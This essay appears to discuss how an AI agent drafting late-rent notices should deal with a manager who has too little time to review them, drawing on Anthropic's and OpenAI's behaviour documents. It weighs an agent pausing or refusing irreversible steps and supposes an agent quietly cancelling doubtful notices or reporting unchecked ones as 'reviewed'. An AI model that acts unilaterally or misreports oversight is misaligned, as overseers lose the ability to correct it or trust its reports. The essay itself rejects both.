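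Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training Claude, but warns that the model may not always live up to it. In the document, the company asks Claude not to undermine "appropriate" human means of overseeing AI, and to give this priority even over its wider ethical principles. For example, if people with the proper authority tell Claude to stop, it should stop and voice any disagreement openly.

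A company that builds a service on Claude is an "operator", and Claude should treat it like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer". Claude should follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, but give them less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do. For a housing agent built on Claude, the landlord would be the operator, the property manager the user, and the tenant a third party. Claude would owe the tenant honesty and consideration but would not represent her interests.

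Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not violate the safety codes that protect other people. Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, and how vulnerable the people involved are. It should avoid severe or irreversible harm even when someone asks for it. But Anthropic does not want Claude to lecture people, or to check in more often than a simple task requires.

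The guidance on operators and honesty has no separate rule for a supervisor who may overrule Claude but has no time to do so, so what follows is inference. A duty not to undermine oversight does not clearly include a duty to strengthen it. However, Anthropic also forbids Claude to create false impressions, including by selective emphasis. Claude would probably break that rule if it recorded a notice as "reviewed by the manager" when she could not have read it. Showing her only the evidence in favour of its own draft would also break the rule.

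According to another passage, Claude need not act as the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and operators can have their own safeguards. That reasoning is weaker when the operator's safeguard is a manager who has 30 seconds to review each case.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its core as a "chain of command", which determines whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asks models to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. It also asks models to limit the damage from their own mistakes by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to make informed decisions.

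The chain of command settles whose approval counts, but not whether that person had time to think. The aim of informed decisions arguably covers this too, since a manager with 30 seconds cannot use a complete file. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a critique of an earlier version of the spec, complained that its examples often came from the "most convenient world". Weak review is an inconvenient case because the manager has the authority to approve the notices and her instruction looks proper.

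### Sixty late-rent notices

Suppose an agent drafts 60 late-rent notices for a property manager who has 30 minutes to approve them, or 30 seconds each. Fifty are reminders that add a $50 late fee. The other ten are formal notices that set a legal deadline, after which the landlord can ask a court to evict the tenant. Properly checking each notice against the ledger and the tenant's messages takes five minutes, so checking all 60 would take five hours. All figures in this example are invented.

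If the agent lists the notices by flat number, the manager can check the first six properly or glance at them all. It would do better to rank them by q × H, where q is the chance that a notice is wrong and H the harm to the tenant if it is:

| Notice | q | H | q × H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder, with no payment or message on file | 0.02 | $50 | $1 |
| Reminder, with an unmatched bank payment of the right amount | 0.50 | $50 | $25 |
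| Formal notice, with a message that a rent subsidy arrives on Friday | 0.10 | $5,000 | $500 |

A ranking by doubt alone would start with the unmatched payment. The formal notice deserves her attention first, even though it is probably correct.

The agent has time that the manager lacks. It can read all 60 files before she starts and place the relevant ledger entry and the tenant's latest message beside each notice, with links to the originals. Suppose this cuts a check from five minutes to two. Her half-hour could then look like this:

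| What she checks | Notices | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All formal notices | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| The most doubtful reminders | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One reminder chosen at random, from the original records | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | | 29 |

The random check is included because the agent may misjudge which notices are doubtful. If it overlooks a message, its summary will look complete and the notice will rank near the bottom. But one check a month can easily miss such errors. If 5% of the low-ranked reminders are wrong, there is a 54% chance that a year of monthly checks finds none of them (0.95 to the power of 12). The landlord would learn more by pooling results from many buildings.

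For the formal notices, the agent could show the manager the records and ask what she would do before showing her its draft. "Send" and "Hold" should each take one click, and the agent should not send a notice she has not opened. RealPage's interface allegedly made refusing more work than accepting, and an agent can remove much of that difference by drafting the written reason for either choice. She would then need less confidence to refuse, according to the formula in the opening section, but the landlord would still control the consequences she faces for a mistaken refusal.

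If a manager holds back a notice because she has misread a date, the agent should tell her so. It should then accept her answer, because a manager with 17 minutes left will lose most arguments with software that can keep arguing indefinitely.

That leaves 47 reminders that nobody has checked. The agent could suggest sending them without the late fee and asking tenants to reply if the records are wrong. Tenants usually know whether they have paid, and a mistaken reminder is easy to correct if it doesn't include a fee. But waiving 47 fees would cost the landlord up to $2,350, so the landlord has to decide.

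The agent should then tell the landlord that the manager checked 13 notices against the records and nobody checked the other 47, because a full check would have taken five hours and the schedule allowed 30 minutes. It should not call the 47 "reviewed". It also should not claim that the 13 checks were careful, since it can observe only how long each file was open.

The wording also affects the manager, who could be fired over a message that she "approved notices without reading them", even though the landlord set the schedule. If agents report on supervisors this way, supervisors will learn to keep files open longer without reading them.

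### Whether the agent should hold anything back

Some people think the agent should follow the landlord's process and let managers, regulators and courts judge whether it is adequate. The landlord may know something the agent doesn't. For example, 30 seconds of review per notice could be enough if an accountant reconciled the ledger that morning. The same model may also work for thousands of landlords, so a misjudgement could be repeated across many of them. And a landlord who is told every month that the review is inadequate may respond by switching on auto-accept.

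This side also has an argument about AI safety. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong forum discussion, argues that if a system has complicated goals, people can't treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign. If a landlord's agent stopped sending the rent notices, for example, the landlord would have to work out whether it was being prudent, had misread the situation or had a fault. If the agent only followed instructions, the landlord could more easily recognise its disobedience as a malfunction. The difficulty would be smaller if the agent resumed when told to and truthfully explained why it had paused.

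Others want the agent to report when human review is weak and to hold off on steps that are hard to undo, because the problem might otherwise go unreported. The manager may be afraid to admit that she cannot keep up, the tenant does not know that nobody read the notice, and the landlord may believe that the reviews are thorough. The agent can see how long the reviews take and has no job to lose, although the landlord can reconfigure or replace it.

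A landlord could also order the agent never to mention review times. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude could probably comply, because operators may keep some information private for business reasons. But it could not tell a tenant that a manager had considered her case if it knew this was false.

An agent can more easily justify reporting that human review is weak than delaying actions, because reporting leaves every decision with the landlord. Delays can also cause harm. If an agent withholds wages until someone has reviewed the timesheets, the workers go unpaid, and an agent that stops a train in a tunnel may strand its passengers. An agent should therefore pause only where the harm from waiting would be easier to undo than the harm from acting. Delaying a formal rent notice usually meets that test, because the landlord loses a day and the tenant may avoid a court case.

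The two sides could come close to agreement if the landlord decided, when setting up the agent, what happens to formal notices that nobody has checked. By default, the agent would hold them and ask whether to send them anyway. If the landlord said yes, the agent would send them, or refuse openly if sending them would be illegal or cause serious harm. The landlord could not later claim that the manager had reviewed them. The two sides would still disagree about landlords who reject this default, and about how serious the harm must be before the agent refuses.

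Tenants are neither operators nor users, and they have no say in any of these rules. *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, by a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, calls for outside oversight of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. An outside body might take up tenants' interests.

Neither side wants the agent to take over the decision. If it quietly cancelled the six notices it doubted most, it might spare several tenants an unjustified fee or a court case. But the manager could not correct its mistakes, because she would not know the notices had existed.
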